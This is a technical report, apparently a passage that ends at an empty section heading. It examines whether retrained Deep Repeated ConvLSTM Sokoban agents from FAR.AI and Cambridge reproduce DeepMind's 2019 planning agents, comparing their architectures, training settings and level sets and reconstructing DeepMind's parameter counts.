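# Do retrained Sokoban agents reproduce DeepMind's original DRC planning agents?

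## Background: Sokoban, the DRC network and the agents compared

Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) is a neural network design from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained DRC networks to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The networks learned by trial and error, without a model of the game, and behaved as though they planned ahead. Other researchers then looked for anything inside a DRC network that deserves to be called a plan. DeepMind's paper lists puzzle levels, videos and a playable demo among its releases, but no trained networks, so these researchers trained their own. The claims that prompted their work concern DeepMind's agents, which leaves open how far findings from the retrained networks apply to the originals.

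A network's design specifies how its parts connect, while training sets its weights, a million or more numbers that start at random values. Changing only the random starting values (the "seed") produces a different network. Finding a plan in one DRC network is therefore evidence about another only to the extent that training tends to reach the same solution each time.

### Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled warehouse. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player cannot pull boxes or push two at once. The networks compared here were all trained on Boxoban, a large collection of computer-generated levels that DeepMind released with its paper. Each level is a 10x10 board with four boxes and four targets. The outer ring is solid wall, which leaves an 8x8 area for play. DeepMind limited each attempt to 120 steps. Its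 agents earned 10 points for solving the level and 1 point for each box pushed onto a target. They lost 1 point for each box pushed off a target and a small amount for every step.

The player cannot pull boxes, so some pushes immediately make the level unsolvable. A box in a corner can never move again, and a box against the outer wall can only move along that wall.

Greedy play can fail in Sokoban because a move that raises the score can also make the level unsolvable. Suppose a target is in a corner and one box is against a wall leading to that corner, with no other target along the wall. The corner is then the only target this box can reach. If the agent scores by pushing a nearer box into the corner, the first box has no target it can reach. To avoid this mistake, the agent has to decide which box goes on which target, and in what order, before it pushes.

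Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, note that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general method. That result concerns boards of any size, so it does not settle how hard an 8x8 board with four boxes is. The corner example better shows what an agent has to get right on a board like this.

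### Learning without a model of the game

Reinforcement learning trains an agent on rewards alone. At each step t a DRC agent sees the board and produces two outputs. The policy $\pi_t$ is a set of probabilities over the possible moves, from which the program draws the agent's next move. The value $v_t$ is an estimate of the rewards still to come,

$$G_t = \sum_{t' \geq t} \gamma^{t'-t} R_{t'}$$

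where $R_{t'}$ is the reward at step t' and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. DeepMind set $\gamma$ to 0.97. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, who retrained DRC at the research organisation FAR.AI, give 30 steps as the median solution length on the training levels. At that distance the 10 points for finishing are worth about 4 at the outset. That is still well above the single point for one box on a target, so the rewards do favour an agent that looks past the first box.

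Training compares what happened with what the value output predicted. If $g_t$ is the return the agent in fact collected (in practice a truncated estimate of it), the policy's weights move in the direction

$$(g_t - v_t)\,\nabla \log \pi_t(a_t)$$

Training makes a move $a_t$ more likely in similar positions if it turned out better than predicted, and less likely if it turned out worse. The method is model-free in the sense that it does not require the network to predict the next board.

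Planning is usually understood as choosing a move by working out where it leads, which requires some way to predict where moves lead. Model-based agents have a component for this. MuZero, another DeepMind system, runs a tree search over a learned model of its environment. *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) describes an agent that typically tries 19 imagined moves in a learned model before each real one. Search also has a practical advantage, because there are far too many possible boards for a network to store a good answer for each, while a planner can compute an answer for any given board.

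Guez and colleagues acknowledged that many definitions of planning require a model, but asked whether a definition should exclude a network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They chose to judge agents by their behaviour instead. This left open how the agents work internally, which later work on retrained networks tries to answer.

Earlier model-free attempts built the structure of a planning algorithm, such as a search tree, into the network's architecture, but DRC has no such structure.

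### The DRC network, step by step

DRC(D,N) is the version of the network with D layers of memory that run N times per move. DRC(3,3) is the most important version for this report.

A small network, the encoder, first processes the picture of the board. Its convolutional layers apply the same small filters at every position in the picture. In DeepMind's version, the encoder's output, $i_t$, is a 10x10 grid with 32 numbers at each square.

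The encoded board then goes to the memory layers. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a standard network component that carries information from one step to the next, with learned gates controlling what it keeps. An ordinary LSTM holds its memory as a flat list of numbers. A ConvLSTM lays the memory out as a grid, here with the same height and width as the encoded board, so that each square of the puzzle has its own patch of memory. Layer d at pass n holds a cell state $c_d^n$ and an output $h_d^n$, and DeepMind's version updates them as

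$$c_d^n = F \odot c_d^{n-1} + I \odot \tanh(u), \qquad h_d^n = O \odot \tanh(c_d^n)$$

Here $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication. The candidate content u comes from convolutions over the encoded board, the output of the layer below, and the layer's own previous output. The gates F, I and O are computed from the same inputs and take values between 0 and 1. F sets how much old memory is kept, I how much new content is added, and O how much the layer passes on. With 32 channels in each state, the three layers of DRC(3,3) store 19,200 numbers on a 10x10 board.

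One pass through the whole stack is a tick. Write s for all the cell states and outputs together, and f for one pass. A full move then takes the memory from $s_{t-1}$ to

$$s_t = \underbrace{f(f(\dots f(s_{t-1}, i_t) \dots, i_t), i_t)}_{N\ \text{times}}$$

Every layer receives the encoded board as input at every tick. Each layer has its own weights and reuses them at every tick, so extra ticks add computation but no parameters, and DRC(1,9) has exactly as many parameters as DRC(1,1). DeepMind compared three ways of arranging nine steps of computation on Sokoban. DRC(1,9), which repeats one layer nine times, performed worse than DRC(3,3). DRC(9,1), which runs nine stacked layers once, learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but ended up about as good.

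The filters in the memory layers cover 3x3 squares, so each layer can move information by only one square. The top-down connection, one of two further connections that help information travel, feeds the output of the last layer into the first layer at the next tick. This increases the longest chain of layers that a signal can pass through within one move of DRC(3,3) from five to nine, which is nearly the width of the board.

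The other connection, pool-and-inject, takes the maximum and the mean over all squares for each channel of a layer's output, passes these through a learned linear map, and copies the result to every square as an extra input at the next tick. Information about one corner can therefore reach the opposite corner in a single tick, though without its exact location. When Guez and colleagues removed pool-and-inject, the agent learned more slowly early on but reached the same final performance. Removing the top-down connection made results vary more between runs and slightly lowered final performance.

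After the last tick, the network flattens the top layer's output into a list and passes it, together with the encoded board, through a fully connected layer of 256 units. It computes the policy and the value from that layer's output. Because of the flattening, the fully connected layer works with only one board size, whereas the convolutional layers before it would run on a board of any size. The fully connected layer also holds most of the parameters, roughly 0.8 million out of 1.29 million in FAR.AI's network.

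Guez and colleagues present DRC as having no special structure beyond standard components. Chung and colleagues partly disagree. They class it among the special architectures and suggest that it does so well on Sokoban because its built-in assumptions suit the game. DeepMind's own comparison gives them some support. After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of test levels, while a version with flat LSTM memory, also three layers run three times, solved 74%. The grid-shaped memory therefore matters a great deal. It gives a network an obvious place to record what will happen at each square, although it contains no planning algorithm, and the retrained networks used it that way.

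### Ticks and thinking steps

DRC(3,3) runs three ticks before every move, in both training and testing. The design fixes this number, and the agent cannot change it for easier or harder boards.

To add a thinking step, an experimenter lets the network process the board for its usual three ticks and update its memory, then discards the chosen move and shows the same board again. DeepMind did this by forcing up to ten "no-ops", actions that change nothing, at the start of a level. A thinking step gives the network more computation but no new information about the board, and the weights do not change.

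Inside the memory layers, the two amount to the same operation. The input $i_t$ is identical each time, so k thinking steps followed by a real move apply f to that input 3(k+1) consecutive times. With six thinking steps, DRC(3,3) runs 21 ticks before its first real move instead of three. The experiment is informative because the weights were trained with three ticks per move. If the extra ticks lead to better play, the network must have learned a computation that remains useful when it continues past the usual three ticks. A network that had merely memorised a response to each kind of board would gain little from processing the same board again.

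### The trained networks

This report compares four sets of trained networks. DeepMind trained the original agents. The Thinker baseline is a DRC that Chung and colleagues retrained to compare with their own agent; their learning curves show it separately from the results they copied from DeepMind's paper. The other two, the FAR AI network and the Cambridge network, are DRC(3,3) networks that their makers trained to study their internal workings. The training methods differ in several ways, including how the board is presented to the network and how long training lasted.

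| Network | Trained by | Trained weights public? |
|---|---|---|
| Original agents (2019) | Guez and colleagues, DeepMind | None among the paper's listed releases |
| Thinker baseline (2023) | Chung and colleagues, University of Cambridge | Unclear; the code for Thinker itself is public |
| FAR AI network (2024) | Taufeeque and colleagues, FAR.AI | Yes, along with the code |
| Cambridge network (2025) | Bush and colleagues, mainly University of Cambridge | Unclear |

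Some of these rows stand for more than one network. DeepMind usually averaged its curves over five independent training runs, and FAR.AI trained five seeds of each design before picking one for close study. The training runs were separate, but the teams that interpreted the results overlap. Stephen Chung and David Krueger worked on both Thinker and the Cambridge network, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI co-wrote both the FAR.AI and Cambridge studies.

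*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces the workings of the same FAR AI network as the 2024 paper, in much finer detail. Most of the agreement between the two papers therefore concerns a single set of weights and does not amount to a second replication. However, an appendix to the 2025 paper reports the same main structures in four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from other seeds.

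## What DeepMind claimed and what it released

To reproduce DeepMind's agents, a retrained DRC must match what Guez and colleagues reported about them. Most of those claims, and the definition of planning they use, are about how the agents behave.

### Planning judged by behaviour

Guez and colleagues observe that definitions of planning that require a model emphasise the mechanism (explicit look-ahead) over its effect (foresight). They take a "behaviourist approach", checking whether an agent generalises across many layouts, learns from relatively little data, and makes good use of extra thinking time.

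Generalisation counts as a sign of planning because no network could memorise a good move for every possible board. DeepMind therefore tested its agents on levels they had not trained on. In Sokoban, DRC(3,3) solved nearly all of these levels, and its success rate fell by only a few points on boards with seven boxes instead of four.

The claim also covers other games. In Boxworld, the player collects coloured keys in the right order, and a wrong choice can leave the player stuck. After 200 million training steps, DRC solved about 80% of Boxworld levels, while the best ResNet, a deep network without memory, solved about 50%. In Gridworld, a route-finding task on a 32x32 board, DRC(3,3) reached 99% after ten million steps, slightly ahead of a network with a planning algorithm built into its structure. Retraining on Sokoban alone can reproduce only part of this evidence.

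The argument about data is that an agent that has learned something like the rules of a game should need fewer examples, because the rules are often easier to learn than the value of every position. A planner should also play better the longer it thinks, especially in games where mistakes are irreversible. DeepMind's DRC networks did solve about 5% more medium levels when no-ops gave them extra steps at the start.

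A planner should have all three properties, but Guez and colleagues do not show that only a planner could have them. Their tests are compatible with several accounts of what happens inside the network. A DRC might hold a sequence of future moves in its memory and revise it. It might compare several such sequences and pick the best, which is closer to what people usually mean by search. It might also represent no future moves and just extract more useful features of the current board with each tick. A DRC that worked this last way could still improve with thinking steps and generalise to new boards. A reader raised this possibility in a comment on *Pacing outside the box*, the post in which FAR.AI announced its network, suggesting that the extra steps could in effect simulate a deeper network that has no memory. Bush and colleagues raise a similar doubt when they ask whether DRC agents plan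 or only follow "complex learned heuristics".

The definition also gives no way to grade an agent that has only some of the properties, such as DRC(1,1), the smallest network. *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024), from the same FAR.AI project, notes that thinking steps helped DeepMind's DRC(1,1) as well as its DRC(3,3). However, DRC(1,1) generalised badly when trained on few levels.

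In their discussion, Guez and colleagues write that their results suggest the networks learn "an algorithm for approximate planning", and that a network appears to compute its plan over many steps. These claims are about what happens inside the network, and the behavioural tests support them only indirectly. Matching every published score with a retrained agent could therefore leave them untested.

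### Training on fewer levels

To test how well the agents learn from fewer distinct levels, DeepMind trained DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) on sets of 900,000, 10,000 and 1,000 of the unfiltered Sokoban levels. With the smaller sets, the agents trained on the same levels many times.

Guez and colleagues tested all the networks on the same unseen levels and compared the results with performance on the training levels. The difference is the generalisation gap:

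$$\text{gap} = \text{share of training levels solved} - \text{share of test levels solved}$$

A network that had memorised its training levels would have a large gap between training and test performance, because memorised solutions are little use on new levels. With 10,000 training levels, the gap was 6.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 points for DRC(1,1). DRC(3,3) also solved more test levels than DRC(1,1) at all three training-set sizes.

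The larger network has about 300,000 more parameters, which might be expected to make it memorise more, and does about three times as much computation per move. The comparison does not show which difference helped. Training DRC(1,9) on the same 10,000 levels would help to separate their effects, because that network does more computation than DRC(1,1) with the same number of parameters.

Networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their training levels than networks trained on larger sets did, although they had less to memorise. Guez and colleagues attribute this to exploration. An agent that learns by trial and error makes progress only on levels that it sometimes solves, and a large collection contains enough easy levels to lead it gradually to harder ones. A network that stalls early could have a small gap between training and test performance because it plays badly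 on both sets, so the gap is hard to interpret without the solve rates.

To avoid the exploration problem, DeepMind also trained both networks to imitate an expert policy's moves instead of learning by trial and error. The two networks had similar training errors on the small sets, but DRC(3,3) again did better on new levels. A Boxworld version of the original experiment, with roughly 22,000, 5,000 and 800 levels, gave results much like those for Sokoban.

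This is good evidence that DRC(3,3) does more than memorise, but weaker evidence that it plans, since good rules of thumb learned from 10,000 boards would also work on new ones.

No one is known to have repeated the small-data experiment on a retrained DRC, so the claim about learning from little data still rests on DeepMind's own networks. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained on all 900,000 unfiltered levels, the setting in which memorising is least likely to help. There is no obvious obstacle to repeating the experiment, because the levels and FAR.AI's training code are public. The results could be compared with the two gaps Guez and colleagues reported at 10,000 levels; for the other sizes, they published curves without exact figures.

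### What is public

Guez and colleagues published the paper in June 2019 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Its appendices give the network's dimensions and main training settings. The Boxoban levels are text files with one character per board square. A copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Boxoban Sokoban levels*, carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits free use and redistribution.

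The project page by Guez and colleagues has videos of the agents and a demo that lets visitors play a selection of the hard levels with the arrow keys. The demo does not run a DRC network, so it cannot be used to examine one.

Neither the paper nor the project page lists trained weights or training code, and no release of weights or code had come to light by October 2026. A release could still exist, but other researchers' actions and comments also suggest there was none. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues took DeepMind's learning curves from the paper's PDF to compare them with their own. A commenter on *Pacing outside the box* called it "a real shame" that the original model was closed source.

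Without the weights, outsiders cannot probe or edit the original agents' memory, or choose a level and watch the agents play it. The missing code makes it harder to resolve doubts about how the agents were built. For example, Guez and colleagues list about 2.04 million parameters for DRC(3,3) on Sokoban, while FAR.AI's version has 1.29 million. DeepMind's authors told Garriga-Alonso and colleagues privately that the two networks are of comparable size and that some of the printed figures were a typographical error.

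### Levels chosen by failure

The level files contain some information about DeepMind's networks, because DeepMind used DRC networks to decide which levels counted as difficult. *boxoban levels* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2018) gives the sizes below for the released files.

| Set | How DeepMind chose the levels | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Generated by a program, with repeats removed | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
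| Medium | A DRC(1,1) with its memory reset at every step failed ten times | 450,000 | 50,000 | None |
| Hard | A DRC(3,3) failed ten times on levels from a separate medium set | 3,332 levels, not split | | |

For the medium set, DeepMind trained a DRC(1,1) whose memory was reset at every time step. It still solved about 95% of the unfiltered levels. DeepMind then generated new levels and kept those that the network failed to solve in ten attempts. Since the network failed only about 5% of levels in a single attempt, at most about 5% of candidates can have passed this filter, so collecting 500,000 medium levels would have taken roughly ten million candidates or more.

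For the hard set, DeepMind trained a DRC(3,3) on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved about 85%. It then ran this network on a separate collection of medium levels, which a different DRC network had already failed to solve, and kept the first 3,332 that the new network failed to solve in ten attempts.

Failing ten times does not make a level impossible for the network. Its moves are partly random, so attempts at the same level can end differently. If a network solves a level with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the level passes the filter with probability

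$$(1-p)^{10}$$

A level that the filtering network solves half the time has about a 0.1% chance of passing the filter, but one that it solves a tenth of the time has a 35% chance. So the network would probably solve some of the hard levels if it tried them again.

Researchers can use the released levels to test a retrained agent on the same kinds of boards that DeepMind used and compare the scores directly. Guez and colleagues describe the sets of 100,000 unfiltered and 50,000 medium levels as test sets in the paper, but these are labelled validation sets in the released files, which also include a separate unfiltered test set of 1,000. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues chose the set of 1,000 so that their numbers would be comparable with DeepMind's. For an agent that solves 99% of levels, a test on 1,000 has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so small differences in score mean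 little. DeepMind counted only 10 levels that appear both in the unfiltered training set and among the 50,000 medium levels, so overlap between the sets is not a serious concern.

For the medium and hard sets, researchers also know that a particular DRC failed on every board. Failing on the same boards would not be good evidence that a retrained network matches the original agents, because DeepMind did not filter the levels with the networks whose results it reported. The main DRC(3,3) trained only on unfiltered levels and kept its memory between moves. The network used to filter the medium set did not keep its memory between moves, and the one used for the hard set trained on a different mix of levels and stopped at about 85%. Another DeepMind network, a DRC(9,1) trained on medium levels, solved 80% of the hard set.

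The hard levels may not capture weaknesses specific to DRC networks. If they did, a different kind of network should do better on them than a DRC that is equally good on unfiltered levels. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compared their ResNet and DRC(3,3) at many points in training and found that, for a given score on unfiltered levels, the two did about equally well on the harder sets. The simplest explanation is that the filters selected levels that are difficult for networks in general, although a real advantage of DRC on difficult boards could be offsetting a bias against it in the filtering.

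DeepMind released the levels that the filtering networks failed on but did not list the candidates they solved, and it reported the main agents' results as overall percentages. If a retrained DRC(3,3) solved and failed the same individual levels as DeepMind's, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared solution than a similar overall score. That comparison would require the original weights or DeepMind's results for each level.

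## Rebuilding the network, the game and the training run

The FAR.AI and Cambridge teams both worked from the settings in DeepMind's paper. FAR.AI's team also asked Arthur Guez and Timothy Lillicrap, two of that paper's authors, about the training setup, and they answered many of the questions.

The FAR AI and Cambridge networks keep the core of the design, and most of the differences are outside it. Both have 32 channels and 3x3 filters in each memory layer, and both learned from the 900,000 unfiltered training levels. Like DeepMind, both teams trained with IMPALA, a method in which many copies of the agent play at once and a central learner updates the shared weights from their games.

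| Setting | Original agents | FAR AI network | Cambridge network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board as the network receives it | 80x80 colour picture, 8x8 pixels per square | 10x10 colour picture, one pixel per square | 8x8 grid, seven on/off numbers per square |
| Encoder | Two layers, 8x8 and 4x4 filters | Two layers, 4x4 filters, purely linear | 3x3 filters |
| Memory grid | 10x10 | 10x10 | 8x8 |
| Reward per step | -0.01 as printed | -0.1 | -0.01 |
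| Actions | Five, by inference | Four | Five |
| Time limit | 120 steps | Random, 91 to 120 | Random, 115 to 120 |
| Discount $\gamma$ | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| $\lambda$ (reach of the training target) | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| Weight of the value loss | 0.5 | 0.25 | Not stated |
| Loss over a batch | Probably summed | Averaged | Not stated |
| Learning rate | 0.0004, falling to 0 over 1.5 billion steps | 0.0004, falling linearly to 0.000004 | 0.0004, falling linearly to 0 |
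| Training length | 1 billion steps for the main results, up to 2 billion for the best | 2.003 billion steps | 250 million steps |

The Thinker baseline has no column because Chung and colleagues describe it in their main text only as their own replication of DRC. Their experiments used the same 900,000 levels.

The retrained Cambridge network uses DeepMind's published rewards and value of $\lambda$, but it was trained on a smaller board and for a much shorter run. The retrained FAR AI network was trained on the original 10x10 board for as long as DeepMind's longest runs, but with a different step penalty and different training settings.

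### The board and the encoder

DeepMind's agents received each square of the puzzle as an 8x8-pixel sprite. The encoder's first layer applies its filters at every fourth pixel and its second layer at every second position, which shrinks the 80x80 picture to a 10x10 grid. Each position in that grid depends on a patch of the picture 20 pixels wide, or two and a half squares.

The FAR AI network takes a picture with one pixel per square, and its encoder has two layers of 4x4 filters that move one pixel at a time, so each output position depends on a patch seven squares wide. The encoder can therefore combine information about squares three or four apart before the memory layers run. In the original agents, most of that information has to travel through the memory layers, one square per layer, or go through pool-and-inject, which discards its location.

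FAR.AI's encoder also has no nonlinear step, so it can only form weighted sums of the colours it receives. A Sokoban square has seven possible states (wall, empty floor, box, player, target, box on a target, player on a target), but a colour consists of three numbers. Weighted sums of three numbers cannot give each of seven states an independent signal, so the memory layers have to do some of the work of telling the states apart. Bush and colleagues' input already separated the states, with one on/off number for each. DeepMind's encoder, which did include a nonlinear step, had to learn to identify each state from its sprite.

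The puzzle is the same in every version, and the network always receives the whole board. But these differences could change where in the network a computation takes place. A researcher who reads the FAR AI network's memory after the first tick may find information that the original agents needed another tick to compute.

The Cambridge team also removed the outer ring of walls. The playable area is still 8x8, but the memory shrinks from 19,200 numbers to 12,288. Networks with a 10x10 grid also have memory for the border squares, which no box or player can ever enter, and they could learn during training to use that memory for something else.

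### Inside the memory layers

In DeepMind's memory layers, the output gate O takes values between 0 and 1, so it can weaken what a layer passes on but cannot reverse its sign. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues used a tanh function for this gate, which gives values between -1 and 1. A positive number in the FAR AI network's cell state can therefore leave the layer as a negative one. Anyone tracing signals through the network cannot tell from a stored number's sign alone whether its effect on the next layer will be positive or negative.

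The three networks implement pool-and-inject differently. In DeepMind's version, the learned linear map mixes the maximums and means of all 32 channels. FAR.AI's version combines each channel's maximum and mean only with each other, which takes 64 weights per layer. The formula that Bush and colleagues give produces a separate result for every square of the board and takes about 133,000 parameters per layer. Convolutional layers normally treat all squares alike, but this version of pool-and-inject lets the Cambridge network treat them differently.

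DeepMind's tests of its own design suggest that such details have little effect on playing strength. Besides removing pool-and-inject, DeepMind tried a simpler gated memory with half as many parameters, which performed almost as well as the ConvLSTM. However, two networks can play equally well and still store information differently, so these tests are weaker evidence about the networks' internal workings.

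### The missing 757,251 parameters

Guez and colleagues list 2,042,376 parameters for DRC(3,3) on Sokoban, while FAR.AI's network has 1,285,125. Both networks were built to the same description, so the difference of 757,251 parameters could mean that FAR.AI rebuilt the wrong network.

FAR.AI's total follows from its description. The encoder has 17,984 parameters, each of the three memory layers 148,800, the fully connected layer 819,456, and the policy and value outputs 1,285. Most of a memory layer consists of filters. It reads four sets of 32 channels (the encoded board, the output of the layer below, its own previous output and the pooled summary) through 3x3 filters and produces 128 numbers per square, 32 for each of the three gates and 32 for the candidate content:

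$$4 \times 32 \times 9 \times 128 = 147{,}456$$

The remaining 1,344 come from constant terms, the pooling weights, and an extra input channel that marks the edge of the board.

DeepMind published no such breakdown, but it did list 1,752,456 parameters for DRC(1,1), which has two fewer memory layers. If all the layers are alike, each one has

$$\frac{2{,}042{,}376 - 1{,}752{,}456}{2} = 144{,}960$$

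parameters. That is within 3% of FAR.AI's figure, so the gap must lie outside the memory layers. There, the original has 1,607,496 parameters and the FAR AI network 838,725.

The most likely place is the fully connected layer of 256 units. In the FAR AI network it takes 3,200 numbers as input, 32 for each of 100 squares. DeepMind's agents also had a shortcut that brought the encoded board, another 3,200 numbers, directly to this layer's input. Joining the two lists end to end would give the layer 6,400 inputs and 819,200 more weights, while adding them number by number would require no extra weights. The paper's wording allows both. Its main text describes the two as "combined" through a skip connection, while an appendix calls the shortcut a residual connection, a term that usually means addition.

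The other parts of the original follow from its printed dimensions, which gives two estimates to compare.

| Part | FAR AI network | Original, lists joined | Original, lists added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 17,984 | 22,592 | 22,592 |
| Fully connected layer | 819,456 | 1,638,656 | 819,456 |
| Policy and value outputs | 1,285 | 1,542 | 1,542 |
| Total outside the memory layers | 838,725 | 1,662,790 | 843,590 |

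Joining the lists gives a total about 3% above the 1,607,496 obtained by subtraction, while adding them gives just over half that number, so joining roughly explains the gap.

The remaining 3% may come from the assumption that all the memory layers are alike. DRC(1,1) has only one layer, so a top-down connection would feed that layer its own previous output, which it already receives. If DeepMind left out this duplicate input, the layer in DRC(1,1) has $32 \times 9 \times 128 = 36{,}864$ fewer weights than a layer in DRC(3,3). The subtraction then gives 126,528 parameters for each layer of DRC(3,3) and 1,662,792 for the rest of the network, just two more than the estimate in the table, which is probably not a coincidence.

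On this reading, the original's memory layers are also somewhat smaller than FAR.AI's. The three inputs other than the pooled summary account for 110,720 parameters in each layer. That leaves 15,808 for pool-and-inject and the edge marker, compared with 38,080 in FAR.AI's network. DeepMind may have fed in the pooled summary without a full set of 3x3 filters, which would lose little because the summary is the same at every square.

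DeepMind's authors privately told Garriga-Alonso and colleagues that the networks were comparable in size and acknowledged misprints, but FAR.AI's paper does not identify the misprinted numbers. DeepMind's figure for DRC(3,3) may be correct, and the error may instead be in the parameter count for its Sokoban ResNet, which appears in the same list. DeepMind gives that count as 52,584,982, but a network with the printed dimensions would have roughly 3 million parameters, and FAR.AI's ResNet has 3,068,421.

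If so, the original DRC(3,3) was about 60% larger than the FAR AI network, with most of the difference in one connection. The private assurance could still be true, since "comparable" is a loose word and the memory layers are similar in size. But the evidence for joined lists is still indirect, and only DeepMind's code or a fuller statement from its authors could confirm that the lists were joined.

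Guez and colleagues found that removing the shortcut had little effect on performance, but the shortcut could have a larger effect on how a network works. Joined lists give the board its own weights into the layer that chooses the move, so the network can react to simple situations without using its memory. Bush and colleagues joined the two lists in the Cambridge network. The FAR AI network's parameter total is inconsistent with joined lists, but consistent with either an added shortcut or no shortcut.

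### Actions, penalties and time limits

All the agents can move up, down, left and right. The Cambridge agent has a fifth action, staying still, which the FAR AI agent lacks. Guez and colleagues give Sokoban five actions, but mention this only in an appendix about I2A, an earlier DeepMind agent that they retrained for comparison. Their thinking-step test also needed an action with no effect on the board.

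Another entry in DeepMind's parameter list supports the same conclusion. DeepMind trained a plain convolutional network with nine layers and no memory as a baseline, and listed it at 2,089,222 parameters. The network's published dimensions give exactly this total with five actions, but 257 fewer parameters with four. So the original agents almost certainly had a no-op available during training.

Without a no-op, an agent that needs more time before a push has to move around or walk into a wall, which matters for any comparison of pacing. The difference doesn't harm the thinking-step tests, because FAR.AI's experimenters can repeat the opening board without a no-op.

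It is less clear which step penalty DeepMind used. Guez and colleagues write that they follow the reward structure of a 2017 DeepMind paper by Racanière and colleagues, and they give a penalty of 0.01 points per step. FAR.AI's agent loses 0.1 points per step. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues do not present this as a change, and they had discussed the training setup with DeepMind's authors. They may have known or assumed that 0.01 was a misprint, which remains unconfirmed, or may simply have used the value in the Sokoban program on which they based their own. The Cambridge team kept the printed value of 0.01.

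A tenfold difference in the penalty has a smaller effect than one might expect, because the discount already makes delay costly. Let V be the discounted total that an agent can expect from its current position, and p the penalty per step. If the agent wastes one step, it pays p and then holds the same prospects one step later, worth $\gamma V$. The wasted step costs

$$V - (-p + \gamma V) = p + (1-\gamma)V$$

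If we count only the 10 points for finishing and the step penalties, an agent that will finish a level on its 30th step has a V of about 3.9 with a penalty of 0.01 and about 2.1 with a penalty of 0.1. Wasting the first step lowers V by 0.13 points with the smaller penalty and by 0.16 with the larger one, roughly a quarter more.

The penalty matters more on levels that the agent fails to solve. Over a full 120 steps, the discounted penalties total 0.3 points at the lower rate and 3.2 at the higher one. The FAR AI agent therefore loses more points when a push ruins a level, which could make it more careful. The higher rate also reduces what it can gain from a long attempt at a difficult level. Which effect is stronger would depend on the level.

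If many copies of the game start together and all stop at step 120, the copies that fail will restart together, and the training data will swing between early and late positions. To prevent this, FAR.AI drew each game's time limit at random between 91 and 120 steps, and the Cambridge team drew it between 115 and 120. FAR.AI's lower limits leave less time for the longest levels, but the median solution takes 30 steps, so the difference should affect few training games.

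### The training settings

Of the numerical settings, $\lambda$ differs most. It controls how far ahead the training target looks before it relies on the network's own value estimate. At each step there is a prediction error

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma v_{t+1} - v_t$$

which is positive when things turn out better than the value output predicted. Leaving aside a correction for slightly outdated games, the target for step t is

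$$g_t = v_t + \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

and the sum stops at the end of the stretch of play used for the update, 20 steps in all three recipes. Suppose that a push opens a route and the value output recognises the benefit only ten steps later. With DeepMind's settings, $\gamma\lambda$ is about 0.94, and 54% of that surprise counts towards the push in the same update. With FAR.AI's settings $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.485, and less than 0.1% does.

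The FAR AI network can still learn that the push was good, but in stages. The value estimate just before the surprise improves first, then the one before that, until the improvement reaches the push. A low $\lambda$ makes the targets less noisy but more dependent on value estimates, which are poor early in training. This could lead a network to represent the value of a position more carefully, though no known run isolates the effect on a DRC network. Unlike the step penalty, $\lambda$ does not change what counts as good play. If the value estimates were perfect, the targets would have the same average for every $\lambda$.

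The halved value-loss weight may not be a real difference. Some programs define the value loss as the squared error and others as half the squared error, so a weight of 0.25 under the first definition is equivalent to 0.5 under the second. Neither paper gives the full formula for the loss.

Averaging the loss instead of summing it also turns out to be almost harmless. The original IMPALA program sums the loss over a batch, and DeepMind's batches contained 32 stretches of 20 steps, or 640 steps. Averaging makes every gradient 640 times smaller. All three teams used Adam, an optimiser that changes each weight by

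$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, v (here not the value output) is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Dividing the gradient by 640 divides both m and $\sqrt{v}$ by 640, so the update stays the same as long as $\epsilon$ shrinks by the same factor. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues did scale $\epsilon$ this way, from 0.0001 to 0.00000015625. They also scaled down the penalties on large outputs and weights, which they believe had essentially no effect anyway. They describe their settings as almost exactly DeepMind's apart from the averaging, which is fair for most of the list but passes over the change in $\lambda$.

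The FAR AI network trained for eight times as many steps as the Cambridge network. (A rounding error added 3 million steps to FAR AI's intended 2 billion, too few to matter.) The Cambridge team used batches half the size of DeepMind's, so its network had more updates for each step of play. If each step was used in one update, the Cambridge network had about 780,000 updates, against 1.56 million for one of DeepMind's main agents after a billion steps. By that measure it had half as much training, though it trained on only a quarter as much play.

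Learning-rate schedules affect any comparison at equal numbers of steps. The Cambridge network had a short training run, and its learning rate had fallen to zero by 250 million steps, so its weights had settled. If DeepMind's decay was linear, an original agent at that point was still training at 83% of its initial rate, and its weights were still changing quickly. The Cambridge network's score at 250 million steps is therefore not directly comparable with the same point on DeepMind's learning curve.

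DeepMind's printed learning-rate schedule reaches zero at 1.5 billion steps, although its best results come from runs of up to 2 billion. If the schedule applied to those runs, the network learned nothing after 1.5 billion steps. FAR.AI's rate never reached zero, so its network kept learning throughout. Training length can affect behaviour as well as scores. In FAR.AI's runs, the benefit of extra thinking steps on medium levels appeared within the first 70 million steps and then slowly shrank, so two networks with the same training setup could differ in how much they benefit just because one trained for longer.

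## Comparing how many levels the agents solve

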